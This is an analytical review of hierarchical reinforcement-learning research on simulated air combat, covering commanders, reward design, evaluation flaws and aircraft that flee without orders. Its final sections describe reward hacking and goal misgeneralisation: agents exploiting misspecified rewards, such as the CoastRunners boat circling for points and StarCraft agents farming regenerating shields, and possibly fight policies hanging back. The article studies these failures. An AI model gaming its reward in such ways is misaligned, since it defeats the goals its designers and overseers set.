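The best commander orders attacks 87 per cent of the time, against about 75 per cent for its opponents, so it may win just because it is more aggressive. Letting a commander choose its target may also help only because it leads to more attacks. Every commander with this choice orders attacks in at least 82 per cent of its commands, and every commander without it does so in less than 79 per cent. Part of this difference may come from the options available. With two possible targets, two of the three options are attacks, so even an untrained commander that picks at random would attack two-thirds of the time. Without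 a choice of target, it would attack half the time.

The commanders that cannot choose a target help to settle this, because they attack about as often as their opponents. One of them, which runs separately for each aircraft and observes two opponents, orders attacks 71.1 per cent of the time, wins 53.5 per cent of its fights and loses 18.4 per cent. Even the weakest separate commander, which orders attacks 75.9 per cent of the time, wins 42.7 per cent and loses 28.2 per cent. Both sides use the same policies and attack at similar rates, so most of this advantage must come from what the commander has learned about when each aircraft should fight and when it should escape.

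Random timing is easy to beat, though. The standard opponents regularly turn to flee just as they get behind an aircraft, wasting their best chance. A short hand-written rule might exploit this as well as a neural network does. For example, it could order an aircraft to escape whenever it is facing away from a nearby opponent that is pointing at it, and to attack otherwise. The commander's training already includes a bonus for ordering an escape in that situation, so the rule would have been an obvious comparison.

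Selmonaj and colleagues also tested the commander against opponents that always attacked. It still won nearly half of its fights but lost more often than in the standard test. Since some fights presumably ended in draws, it probably kept an advantage, which is a better sign than beating opponents given random orders. Against opponents that only tried to escape, it hardly ever lost and won more often than it drew, although draws were more common than usual.

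The result against constant attackers also implies that random escapes weaken the standard opponents. A team that always attacked, with no commander, would therefore probably beat them too, by a margin that neither article reports. No published test has the agents fly the same fight and escape policies against the standard opponents under a random or fixed selector, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 63.7 per cent wins and 16.2 per cent losses depends on learned decisions.

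In the closest published test, every aircraft fought throughout. Agents with the finished fight policy beat opponents with the weaker previous version in teams of two to five, but the opponents also had more ammunition, so the result can't serve as the missing baseline. The right test would have been easy to run, because IDSIA's code has a switch that removes the commander from an evaluation and a separate setting for how often the opponents fight, which is 75 per cent by default.

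*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), by another team, does report a comparison of this kind. Its learned selector switches between several low-level policies in one-on-one fights. Against every opponent, the selector won at least as often as the best of those policies did on its own, and against many it won significantly more often, which is direct evidence that switching helped in that system.

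### Larger and outnumbered teams

The commander trained only in three-against-three fights, but Selmonaj and colleagues also tested it with other team sizes. It won more than half of its fights at sizes from two against two to five against five, with draws becoming more common as the teams grew. With ten or fifteen aircraft on each side, most fights ended in draws, even though the researchers doubled the time limit from 500 steps to 1,000. Wins still outnumbered losses at these sizes, an improvement on the even odds of 2023.

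The rise in draws is hard to interpret because a team must destroy every opponent to win, which becomes harder as teams grow. Suppose each opponent has a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed before time runs out, independently of the others. A team would then destroy all its opponents 73 per cent of the time when facing three, but only 21 per cent of the time when facing 15. The number of aircraft destroyed and lost per fight would be a better measure of whether coordination breaks down in a large battle. It might break down because, in a fight of 15 against 15, the commander ignores 13 of the opponents each time it gives an order.

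When two aircraft faced four or three faced five, wins, losses and draws were roughly balanced, which Selmonaj and colleagues see as a sign of robustness. The result is impressive because a team of two must eliminate four opponents to win. But these opponents flee at random a quarter of the time, so the result reflects their weakness as well as the commander's skill.

### Why training scores are a poor guide

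Four of the commanders that could choose their targets finished training with almost the same average reward, about 1, but their win rates ranged from 48.2 to 63.7 per cent. When Selmonaj and colleagues compared three network designs for the commander, all three likewise reached comparable rewards, but the one with a memory of earlier observations did clearly better in evaluation.

One possible reason is that the reward counts individual kills and losses, while a win requires destroying the whole enemy team. Three kills in one fight and one in the next earn the same reward as two kills in each, but only the uneven pair includes a win. Another possible reason is that the evaluation uses a single finished network, which may be better or worse than its training average. Repeated training runs would help distinguish between these explanations.

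### Tests of the fight and escape policies

Selmonaj and colleagues compared three reward schemes for the fight policy in two-against-two fights with scripted opponents. Individual rewards did best and the shared reward did worst. The third scheme applied the 2-point penalty for shooting down a teammate to the downed aircraft as well as the shooter, which gave aircraft a reason to stay out of each other's line of fire.

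It made friendly kills rarer, but the aircraft also destroyed fewer opponents, and more fights ended in draws. Selmonaj and colleagues concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire improves combat performance, and they kept the original reward. Their conclusion follows from their scoring, which lets a team win even if it shoots down one of its own aircraft. An air force would probably weigh the trade-off differently, and a win rate doesn't show how often it arises.

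The experiments measured the escape policy by how long fights lasted, up to a limit of 300 steps. Adding a reward for distance, or for distance and speed together, gave slightly shorter survival than penalties alone. Aircraft trained for speed lost more often in evaluation, and the rendered fights suggested that this was because they kept flying off the map. In real airspace, leaving the area might have let them escape.

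The finished escape policy then faced opponents using the finished fight policy. In teams of up to three, the whole team escaped in more than half of the fights. Larger teams succeeded less often, partly because losing even one aircraft counts as a failure. Ordering an escape therefore by no means guarantees safety, and the commander has to learn when one is worth attempting.

When Selmonaj and colleagues skipped the curriculum and trained the fight policy directly against the scripted opponents, it did worse. They also compared ways of training a team of three, and a single network controlling all three aircraft did worst in both training and evaluation. Fully independent learners did about as well in training as the standard scheme, centralised training with decentralised execution, but worse in evaluation. Under the standard scheme, most of the remaining losses came from head-on passes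 in which both aircraft fired at once.

### The comparison with a flat agent

The experiments described so far compared one hierarchical design with another, or commands with random orders. To show that the hierarchy itself helps, Selmonaj and colleagues compared it with a flat (non-hierarchical) agent. In 2023 they mentioned that a standard system of this kind had performed very poorly, but did not include the results. They reported the comparison in 2025, and the hierarchical system was clearly better. The flat agent never matched the training performance that the fight policy had reached by the end of level 3, halfway through the fight policy's training. It also did worse than the commander's team in three-against-three fights.

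But the flat agent differed from the hierarchical system in several other ways, and Selmonaj and colleagues' own tests suggest that some of these would have hurt it:

- It had no curriculum and trained directly against the scripted opponents of level 3. Skipping the curriculum also made the fight policy worse.
- It used a centralised network for the whole team, the arrangement that came last when they compared ways of training aircraft to fight.
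- Its reward combined fighting and escaping, including 0.1 points for every step spent more than 13 kilometres from an opponent. A reward of that size had weakened the effect of the penalties in the escape tests.
- It observed only the nearest opponent, while the commander observed two.
- It never trained against learned opponents, whereas the commander trained against the same kind of random mixture that it later faced in evaluation.

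Any of these might explain part of the flat agent's poor result. The comparison shows that hierarchy, curriculum, league play and separate rewards together beat a simple alternative, but not how much of the improvement comes from splitting command from control. The later three-dimensional study, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, doesn't resolve this either, because it again omits tests of the individual components and compares the hierarchy only with a flat network.

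Research on other tasks gives some reason to doubt that the split itself accounts for most of the benefit. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested the supposed benefits of hierarchy one by one on simulated walking, navigation and object handling. Hierarchical agents did better mostly because they explored better, trying out more useful behaviour while learning. Flat agents with simpler exploration methods inspired by hierarchy did about as well. In a survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) still consider it unclear which kinds of problem benefit from a hierarchy.

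Air combat may be one of those problems, since it combines split-second control with slower tactical choices. But a similar explanation could apply to the Swiss system. Its commander starts with policies that can already fight and escape, so it doesn't have to learn by trial and error how to get behind an opponent. A flat agent would have the same head start if it began with the finished fight policy and then trained against the commander's opponents, with the commander's information and rewards. If it still lost more often, the case for a separate commander would be much stronger.

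## What changed with realistic flight physics

In the first two Swiss studies, an aircraft could turn hard without losing speed and never changed altitude. Selmonaj and colleagues announced in 2023 that they would move to three-dimensional aircraft models, and in October 2025 they published the result, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The new environment uses JSBSim, an open-source simulator that calculates an aircraft's motion from the forces acting on it. An aircraft now loses speed in a hard turn, gains speed in a dive, and hits the ground if it is flown badly. Lockheed Martin used the same simulator for its AlphaDogfight agent, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* describes its fidelity as uniquely high among the simulators in related work.

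Each team has both F-16s, which are supersonic and highly manoeuvrable, and A-4 Skyhawks, which are subsonic but handle very well at low altitude. Both types carry the same cannon and no missiles, because guided long-range weapons could make close combat unnecessary. The low-level policies now control the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle instead of picking a new heading, so each network has to learn to fly the aircraft before it can learn combat.

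The cannon is much less realistic than the flying. Its weapon engagement zone reaches 3.5 kilometres, nearly three times the longest firing range the US Navy's training manual recommends. An aircraft under fire inside the zone has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at every simulation step. The study gives the length of a step as 0.01 seconds, so 0.03 seconds of continuous fire destroys the target 99 per cent of the time. The first pilot to point the aircraft's nose within a few degrees of an opponent at that range will therefore almost certainly win.

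### Attack, engage and defend

The commander now has three low-level policies to choose from. Attack is for destroying the nearest opponent, engage for getting into position behind it, and defend for getting away. Each policy loses 0.1 points per shot and 5 points if the aircraft crashes, leaves the map or gets shot down. The other rewards differ:

| Policy | Reward at each step | Reward for a kill |
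|---|---|---|
| Attack | up to 0.05 for position, under looser rules than engage | 1 to 10 |
| Engage | up to 0.05 for position | none |
| Defend | the change in distance to the opponent, divided by the size of the map | none |

These small rewards at every step solve a problem of the two-dimensional fight policy, which earned nothing until it destroyed something. The engage policy's position reward multiplies four factors and takes the square root. Two of the factors depend on the angles between the aircraft, one on distance and one on the aircraft's own roll angle. Each is 1 at its ideal value and shrinks as the aircraft departs from it. The roll factor is

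exp( −(roll / 25°)² )

Lowering the reward when an aircraft banks is an odd choice for a dogfight, because an aircraft has to bank to turn. At 60 degrees of bank the factor is about 0.003, and an aircraft in an otherwise perfect position gets only 6 per cent of the maximum reward. The attack policy's position reward contains the same factor, so both policies get most of this reward in nearly level flight.

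The kill reward for attack is 5.5 + 4.5 cos ω, which Selmonaj and colleagues say is higher when the attack comes from further behind the opponent. That is correct if ω is the angle from the opponent's tail. However, they define ω as the antenna train angle, which in its usual sense is close to zero whenever a cannon shot hits, so every kill would earn almost 10. They may have swapped the symbols for the two angles.

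In either case, the attack policy has a stronger incentive to take risks than the old fight policy. An aircraft that makes a perfect kill and is then shot down has a net score of 5 points, whereas under the 2025 two-dimensional rules its net score would have been zero at best.

The defend reward adds points whenever an aircraft's distance from its opponent increases and subtracts points whenever it decreases. If the map is 50 kilometres across and the aircraft widens the gap from 5 to 15 kilometres, it gains 10/50, or 0.2 points, however many steps that takes. If the opponent then closes the gap again, the aircraft loses 0.2 points, although discounting makes the later loss count for slightly less.

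This avoids a flaw in the two-dimensional version, where the distance reward could outweigh the penalty for being destroyed. Here the aircraft would have to increase its distance from an opponent by the full size of the map to earn one point, and it loses 5 points if it is shot down. But the reward still measures safety by distance, so a sharp turn out of an opponent's line of fire earns nothing at that moment unless it also increases the distance.

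Each aircraft type has its own version of the three policies, which makes six networks. They train in one-on-one fights because Selmonaj and colleagues expected information about other aircraft to distract from precise control. Training has four levels. The opponent flies to random preset locations at the first level, and targets the learner and fires at the second. The learner fights itself at the third level and a randomly chosen level 3 policy at the fourth. The fourth level helped. In duels against its level 3 version, the finished attack policy won 64 per cent and lost 15 per cent in the F-16, and won 56 per cent and lost 19 per cent in the A-4.

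### One commander per aircraft type

The two-dimensional system used one commander network for both aircraft types, while the new system trains a separate commander for each type. The commander still runs separately for each aircraft. It receives data on that aircraft, the two nearest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft, then selects attack, engage or defend.

The commander can no longer choose which enemy to attack, since the low-level policies only receive data about the nearest one. This is surprising, because choosing the target had raised the win rate in all eight two-dimensional comparisons. Selmonaj and colleagues also dropped the bonuses for well-timed commands. The commander earns between 1 and 5 points for a kill, depending on the angle, and loses 5 when its aircraft is destroyed.

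The commanders train in three-against-three fights. Their opponents again have no commander and select their behaviour at random, with fixed probabilities of 40 per cent for attack, 40 per cent for engage and 20 per cent for defend.

### A different training algorithm

The study also replaces proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a newer method from *Simple Policy Optimization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), designed to fix a weakness in PPO's clipping. All actions share the same network, so updates meant for other actions can still push a good action's probability past the clipping limit. The clipped formula is flat past that limit, so nothing pulls the probability back.

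Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) uses a penalty instead of a cut-off. For each action, it maximises

ρA − (|A| / 2ε) · (ρ − 1)²

A is the advantage and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The Swiss study sets ε to 0.25. For an action with an advantage of 0.5 and an old probability of 10 per cent, raising the probability to 12.5 per cent increases the value from 0.50 to its maximum of about 0.56. At 15 per cent the value is back at 0.50, so training pushes the probability down again. With clipping at the same limit, 12.5 per cent and 15 per cent would have the same value.

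Xie and colleagues found that SPO's advantage over PPO was greatest in deep networks. With seven-layer policy networks, SPO beat PPO on all six simulated control tasks, and PPO's performance collapsed on most of them. With three layers, PPO did better on three of the six. The Swiss networks have only a few layers, so there was little reason to expect a large gain from switching to SPO.

Selmonaj and colleagues adapted SPO to several agents by training the commanders with centralised critics, as in the earlier studies. They also tried a third algorithm, soft actor-critic, for the low-level policies, where it did worst. They suggest this was because it kept learning from stored experience of opponents' outdated behaviour. That explanation doesn't fit the test well, because they compared the algorithms at level 1, where the opponent follows preset locations and doesn't learn.

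### The results

For the evaluation, Selmonaj and colleagues made the opponents more aggressive, with 70 per cent attack, 20 per cent engage and 10 per cent defend. They also let fights run ten times as long as in training, because otherwise most of the larger battles ended in draws. Each row below covers 1,000 fights, and all figures are percentages.

| Team size | Agent | Win / draw / loss | Attack | Engage | Defend |
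|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3 | Commander, SPO | 90 / 3 / 7 | 76 | 20 | 4 |
| | Commander, PPO | 88 / 3 / 9 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| | Flat agent | 0 / 2 / 98 | 100 | – | – |
| 5 against 5 | Commander, SPO | 87 / 4 / 9 | 77 | 18 | 5 |
| | Commander, PPO | 82 / 6 / 12 | 59 | 36 | 5 |
| | Flat agent | 0 / 5 / 95 | 100 | – | – |
| 10 against 10 | Commander, SPO | 83 / 6 / 11 | 72 | 21 | 7 |
| | Commander, PPO | 80 / 7 / 13 | 61 | 33 | 6 |
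| | Flat agent | 0 / 6 / 94 | 100 | – | – |

The 90 per cent figure can't be compared with the 63.7 per cent of the two-dimensional study, because the aircraft, weapons, opponents and time limit all changed. As in two dimensions, the results show that the commanders choose much better than chance, since their opponents fly with low-level policies from the same training and attack almost as often as the SPO commander's team.

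SPO wins more often than PPO at all three team sizes, but only its lead at five a side exceeds sampling error. That lead is 5 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3.2. The leads of 2 points at three a side and 3 points at ten a side are within their margins of about 2.7 and 3.4. Pooling the three sizes makes it fairly clear that this SPO commander is better than this PPO commander.

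It is unclear whether SPO is the better algorithm, because the study reports no repeated training runs. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), which also uses an F-16 in JSBSim, reports air-combat scores with spreads of roughly 2 to 8 points. If the Swiss results vary that much between training runs, SPO's lead of 2 to 5 points could easily be luck.

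I think the columns on the right are more informative. The two commanders win almost equally often, but in three-against-three combat one attacks 76 per cent of the time and the other 56 per cent.

The exact balance between attack and engage therefore seems to matter little, perhaps because both policies steer the aircraft toward a similar position for much of a fight.

Selmonaj and colleagues interpret the same columns as evidence of strategy, and say the SPO commander becomes more cautious as the battles grow. Its use of defend rises from 4 to 7 per cent, but its use of attack stays between 72 and 77 per cent. These figures are also averages over whole fights, so they don't show whether aircraft defend when they are in danger or whether teammates coordinate. The researchers leave analysing when the commander picks each policy to future work.

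### Why the flat agent won nothing

The gap between 0 and 90 per cent may not be due to hierarchy alone, because the flat agent had neither a curriculum nor league play. It started from an untrained network and immediately faced opponents flying the finished policies. An untrained network can't keep a simulated F-16 in the air for long, let alone get behind an experienced opponent, so it would rarely have come across anything useful to learn from. The published losses don't distinguish aircraft that were shot down from aircraft that crashed.

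The commanders, by contrast, started with six networks that could already fly and fight. Based on the published training times, training those networks and the two commanders took up to about 660 hours on a 32-core processor. The flat agent also had a simpler network, without the attention module. It observed the whole battle, which Selmonaj and colleagues suspected made precise control harder to learn.

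The study includes no ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. As in the two-dimensional work, the most useful ablation would have been to have the team use only the fully trained attack policy against the same opponents. If that team won 85 per cent of its fights, nearly all of the advantage would come from training the low-level policies.

SUPSI, the university of applied sciences that IDSIA partly belongs to, says in a news item that the hierarchical architecture significantly improves learning efficiency and performance. The experiment supports that claim only for the hierarchy combined with its training scheme.

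### How long a command lasts

A command ends when an aircraft is destroyed or after 15 low-level steps, whichever comes first. At the stated 0.01 seconds per step, the commander would choose a new command at least every 0.15 seconds. In that time, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers less than 40 metres, and a human pilot would barely have begun to react.

On that time scale, a single choice is hardly a strategy. The commander would be switching rapidly between commands, and could blend attack and engage into one manoeuvre by alternating between them. The 4 per cent of commands that select defend might be one sustained retreat or many separate commands too brief to change the aircraft's course. A commander can still follow a longer plan by repeating a command, but the published averages don't show whether it does.

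The stated step length for low-level policies, a hundredth of a second, looks doubtful given the discount factor of 0.995 per step. A reward would lose half its value in about 138 steps, or 1.4 seconds, and a reward ten seconds away would keep less than 1 per cent. The printed range for the defend reward doesn't fit that step length either, since reaching its maximum of 0.1 would require the gap to grow by a tenth of the map in one step.

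Most likely, 0.01 seconds is the time step for JSBSim's internal calculations, and the policies act less often. A command would last up to 1.5 seconds if they acted ten times a second, or up to 15 seconds if they acted once a second. But the study explicitly equates 0.01 seconds with one environment step. Its claims about strategy depend heavily on which interpretation is right.

### The link to VR-Forces and human pilots

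In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) connected the agents, which were trained in a different simulator, to VR-Forces, a commercial program from MAK that simulates military scenarios on land, at sea, in the air and in space. People can fly against the agents or alongside them, using a joystick or controller in a purpose-built cockpit.

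The connection uses Distributed Interactive Simulation, a standard that lets separate simulators share one virtual battlefield. VR-Forces sends each aircraft's position, orientation and velocity. The commander selects a low-level policy, which calculates the next control movements. JSBSim can then simulate the flight and send the aircraft's new state back, or VR-Forces can receive the control movements and simulate the flight itself. The second method is the harder test, because the policy has to fly in a simulator whose physics may differ from the one it trained in. Neither paper reports how well the agents fly that way, and all the win rates above come from the group's own environment.

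Selmonaj and colleagues plan to record how people fly against the agents, collect feedback from real pilots and use both for imitation learning, in which a network learns from human examples. They are also building a version that trains directly inside VR-Forces, and the October study adds plans for algorithms that look ahead before choosing. They want the agents to remain "supportive rather than autonomous" in life-critical situations. However, the link they describe lets people fly an aircraft but not overrule the commander. They have published no results from matches with pilots and do not appear to have released another air-combat study since.

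## When an aircraft set to fight flees instead

In their 2025 article on the two-dimensional system, Selmonaj and colleagues describe a behaviour that their win rates don't show. When they watched some rendered fights, they noticed that aircraft sometimes fled while running the fight policy. Their one example is a fight in which the team had more aircraft than its opponents, perhaps many more. They write that fleeing might count as a failure, because the aircraft should keep fighting instead of leaving the map, and because only the commander should make tactical decisions. They suggest that the aircraft had too little training in very lopsided fights.

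This is all the published evidence. It shows that aircraft sometimes flee without being commanded to, but not how often, because the article doesn't give the number of fights inspected or the number in which an aircraft fled. The article also doesn't define fleeing or report whether the aircraft came back. The suggested cause is a guess that the researchers did not test.

Rare uncommanded fleeing wouldn't be detectable from the win rates. If it spoiled one fight in a hundred, it would lower the win rate by at most one percentage point, well within the 3-point margin of error. It's unclear where the lopsided fights came from, since the learned team was outnumbered in both of the uneven match-ups in the published tests, two against four and three against five. Either the researchers ran other match-ups without publishing the results, or the fights became lopsided as opponents went down.

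### Explanations based on training

The researchers' explanation has some support from research on video games. Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues (2016), in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, trained networks to control small armies in the strategy game StarCraft. They also tested the networks with different numbers of units, because a network can learn a strategy that works only for the numbers it trained with. The Swiss fight policy trained only in fights that started at two against two. It could practise two against one once an opponent was down, but never five against one.

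However, the fight policy cannot directly detect that a fight is lopsided, because it receives data about only one opponent and the nearest friend. A fight of five against one can therefore produce exactly the same inputs as a fight of two against one. Extra friends can affect the policy's behaviour only indirectly, for example because the nearest friend will tend to be closer and the opponent will more often be turning towards another aircraft. Such combinations may have been rare in training, but that is a more specific claim than the article's, and nobody has checked it.

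The limited view also suggests a different explanation. A policy that has learned to be careful in even fights will be just as careful when its team has a huge advantage, because the advantage isn't in its input data. In that case, a person watching is more likely to notice the fleeing in lopsided fights because it looks absurd there, not because those fights cause it.

The training opponents may also have made hanging back worthwhile. The scripted opponents of level 3 go for the nearest aircraft, so an aircraft that stays further away than its teammate avoids attack and may get a shot at the opponent's tail while the opponent chases the teammate. In a larger team, some teammate is nearly always closer to the opponents, so an aircraft with this habit could hang back for most of the fight.

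Those opponents also fled at random times. The learning aircraft would not have copied them, but their fleeing changes which tactics earn the most reward. If attackers often break off by themselves, running away for a while is a good defence. Chasing a fleeing opponent can also lead to the edge of the map, where the penalty is 5 points, so the policy may have learned to let distant opponents go.

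Two more possible explanations involve the change in map size between training and use. The fight policy trained on maps 30 kilometres across, but under the commander it flies on maps 50 kilometres across. If the program scales positions by map size, the same input now represents a different distance. If it uses a fixed scale, about 64 per cent of the larger map lies outside the range of positions the policy trained on. Either could disturb how the policy handles the map's edge.

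The other possibility is that the commander sometimes points the fight policy at the wrong opponent, or at none. In training, the policy always received data about the nearest opponent, but the commander can select the second nearest. An aircraft that turns towards a distant target may seem to be fleeing a close one. When only one opponent is left, the commander can still select the missing second one. It loses 0.1 points for doing so, so the designers evidently expected this, but the article does not specify what data the fight policy then receives. Selecting a missing opponent would fit the researchers' example well, because it can only happen when few opponents remain.

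### What the reward makes worthwhile

Besides the side effects of training described above, the reward itself gives an aircraft reasons to flee. In the 2025 design, the fight policy's reward is the escape policy's reward plus a reward for kills, so both have the same penalties, including 2 points for being destroyed or for destroying a friend. When there's no prospect of a kill, the two policies have the same incentives, so the fight policy does best by escaping.

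A simple calculation shows how good the prospect has to be. Call the probability that an attack ends in a kill k, and the probability that it ends in the aircraft's own destruction d. Take a kill as worth 1.5 points, the middle of the range that the article prints. Then

value of attacking = 1.5k − 2d

Staying away costs nothing by itself, so its value is zero if the aircraft can do it safely. Attacking is better only when

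k > (4/3) d

To break even, an attacker therefore has to be at least a third more likely to kill than to die. If the chance of a kill is 40 per cent, the expected score from attacking is positive only when the risk of death is below 30 per cent. In an even duel, with a 50 per cent chance of each, the expected score is −0.25, so a pilot who cared only about this score would decline to fight.

The required ratio of 4/3 depends on how many points a kill earns. By the printed formula, a careful shot from directly behind earns only about 1 point, so a kill would have to be twice as likely as death. The ratio is higher still if the danger comes before the chance of a kill. An agile aircraft that approaches the slower type head-on, for example, has to cross 2.5 kilometres inside the opponent's cannon range before its own cannon can reach. If the danger comes ten steps earlier, discounting reduces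 the kill's value to 0.9 points, and the required ratio rises to about 2.2.

On the other hand, staying away is rarely safe when somebody is chasing you. If w is the probability of being destroyed anyway while staying away, the condition becomes

k > (4/3) (d − w)

An aircraft in a large team can have more reason to stay out of the fight than an aircraft on its own, because its allies may make it safer to flee. Suppose the risk of death is 30 per cent when attacking and 20 per cent when fleeing a pursuer. A 13 per cent chance of a kill is then enough to make attacking worthwhile. If allies keep the opponent so busy that fleeing is completely safe, the chance of a kill has to exceed 40 per cent.

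Allies also make attacking less rewarding when they take the kill first, but this doesn't give an aircraft a reason to flee. Suppose an attack has a 50 per cent chance of a kill and a 30 per cent risk of death, which makes it worth 0.15. If an ally destroys the opponent first half the time, the aircraft loses half its chance of a kill but also avoids half the danger, because a destroyed opponent can't shoot. The attack is still worth 0.075.

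Fleeing becomes better only if the allies reduce our aircraft's chance of a kill without reducing its risk. An ally might be closing in from behind while the opponent is still pointing at our aircraft. With a 25 per cent chance of a kill and the full 30 per cent risk, attacking is worth −0.225. The risk of friendly fire can also make fleeing better. If several aircraft converge on one target, even a 5 per cent chance of hitting a friend lowers the expected reward by 0.1 points, enough to cancel the 0.075. The policy gets no reward for the team's victory, so an aircraft that leaves the last opponent to its allies gives up only its own chance of a kill.

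These sums show an incentive, but the network may not have learned to follow it. The policy does not seem to avoid fights in general, since aircraft of both types averaged about 1 point per fight against the scripted opponents, which they could only have earned by destroying them. The incentive is also a poor explanation for an aircraft that flies off the map, as the researchers' wording suggests some did, because no penalty is larger. Discounting weakens this objection, because a loss of 5 points that is 18 steps away counts slightly less than an immediate loss of 2, so an aircraft about to be shot might run for the edge. But a team with a large advantage should rarely face that danger.

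The 2023 version's fight policy had no penalty for being shot down, so it had much less reason to avoid a risky attack. Selmonaj and colleagues reported no uncommanded fleeing that year, but they may not have looked for it. Running both versions in the same fights would be a better comparison.

### Would a different reward help?

Sharing rewards within the team could make this problem worse. If an aircraft receives half of what its teammates earn, it gets 0.75 points for an ally's kill while staying safe. Making the kill itself would earn it only 0.75 more, and being destroyed would still lose it 2 points. Attacking would therefore be the better choice only if a kill were about 2.7 times as likely as its own death. This fits the Swiss researchers' suspicion that sharing rewards had produced "lazy agents".

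Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, had the opposite experience in simulated long-range combat. When they rewarded each aircraft individually, for example for getting closer to an opponent, the aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. They switched to a team reward, and Brazilian fighter pilots who reviewed recordings of the resulting fights recognised mutual support between the aircraft. The tests of individual rewards were informal, so they don't prove that the team reward caused the change in behaviour.

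The type of team reward may matter more. Instead of sharing out points for kills, Dantas and colleagues use a reward that partly measures, at every step, how well the team's aircraft point at the opponents while the opponents point elsewhere, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a two-against-two fight, an aircraft that turns from facing both opponents to facing directly away lowers this score by 0.5 for as long as it keeps that heading. The team therefore loses reward as soon as an aircraft turns away, whereas the two-dimensional Swiss design has no penalty for turning away.

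The simplest way to discourage waiting would be a small penalty at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 2 points over a long fight. But if the penalty were any higher, an aircraft with no hope of a kill would score better by getting shot down at once.

The three-dimensional system in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has rewards that favor attacking much more. The reward for the best kill is twice the penalty for being destroyed, so an attack breaks even if that kill is half as likely as being destroyed. An aircraft that flees also gives up the small reward for a good position. But the study tests only teams of equal size and reports nothing about uncommanded fleeing, so it's unknown whether the change in rewards solved the problem.

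The reward for approaching may have created a different problem. A perfect position earns 0.05 points per step, so with a discount factor of 0.995, holding it indefinitely is worth 0.05 / 0.005 = 10 points, as much as the best possible kill. A kill ends a training duel, and the aircraft stops earning points for its position. An aircraft sitting perfectly behind its opponent therefore gains nothing by shooting promptly, as long as it can stay there safely. Real opponents move too much for this to work for long, and the trained attack policy wins most of its duels, but the reward for approaching still partly competes with the reward for a kill.

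### Aircraft that shoot while escaping

Likewise, an aircraft that the commander sets to escape can still fire, and it sometimes destroys opponents. When Selmonaj and colleagues evaluated the escape policy in 2025, they recorded a separate outcome for fights in which the escaping team killed at least one opponent.

The escape policy receives no reward for a kill, but destroying a pursuer removes a threat. If the pursuer has a 30 per cent chance of shooting the aircraft down, destroying it avoids an expected loss of up to 0.6 points. Using ammunition carries no penalty, so the reward favours firing at any opponent the aircraft might hit, as long as no friendly aircraft is in the way. This incentive arises because the designers rewarded survival, and shooting is one way to survive. An aircraft told to "escape" therefore won't necessarily cease fire.

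The designers could easily prevent this by disabling the weapons whenever the escape policy is running. They couldn't use a similar rule to stop aircraft fleeing under the fight policy, because a ban on turning away would also block useful repositioning manoeuvres, which can begin with the same turn as a pointless retreat.

### Four things that can look like flight

An aircraft flying away from its opponent may be following orders. The best commander in the 2025 study ordered an escape in 12.9 per cent of its commands, so an observer needs the command log as well as the tracks to tell whether an aircraft was ordered to flee. Even with the log, an observer may misjudge an aircraft whose command has just changed from escape to attack. The agile aircraft takes at least 36 seconds to turn around and the slower one at least 51, so either may still be flying away after it has begun to carry out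 the attack command.

The aircraft may also be opening some distance so it can turn back for a shot from behind. A fight policy that could never break off an approach would perform badly in combat. If this repositioning improves the team's chances, the researchers' expectation that only the commander should make tactical decisions is too strict.

The policy may instead have learned an exploit, a way of scoring well that the designers didn't intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the reward is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't match what the designers want. The best known involves a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished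 the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

Another of their cases is closer to air combat. In a StarCraft benchmark, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. One type of enemy can regenerate its shields, so the agents let these enemies recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying them. The corresponding exploit in the Swiss system would be for an aircraft to avoid a fight that is too risky for it individually, even though the team needs to win that fight.

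Finally, the policy may be making a mistake in a situation its training didn't prepare it for. Some of these mistakes are simple incompetence, such as flying off the map. In others, the agent remains skilful but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran expertly to the right-hand end.

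Their experiment with keys and chests is a better match for lopsided fights, because only the proportions changed between training and testing. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless. Similarly, a fight policy that learned to stay alive until a good shot came up might keep doing so even when its team outnumbers the enemy and could attack at little risk.

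*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds to the definition that the agent must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. The definition would then cover an aircraft that skilfully keeps its distance from a lone opponent it could easily destroy, but not one that gets lost near the edge of the map.

### How to tell them apart

Langosco and colleagues point out a practical difference between these failures. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. Each of the four explanations therefore predicts something different about a retreat:

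| Explanation | Command | Fight reward, compared with attacking | Team's chance of winning, compared with attacking | In even fights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's order | escape | either | either | present |
| Sound repositioning | attack | higher | same or higher | present |
| Learned exploit | attack | higher | lower | probably present |
| Error outside the training range | attack | lower | usually lower | rare |

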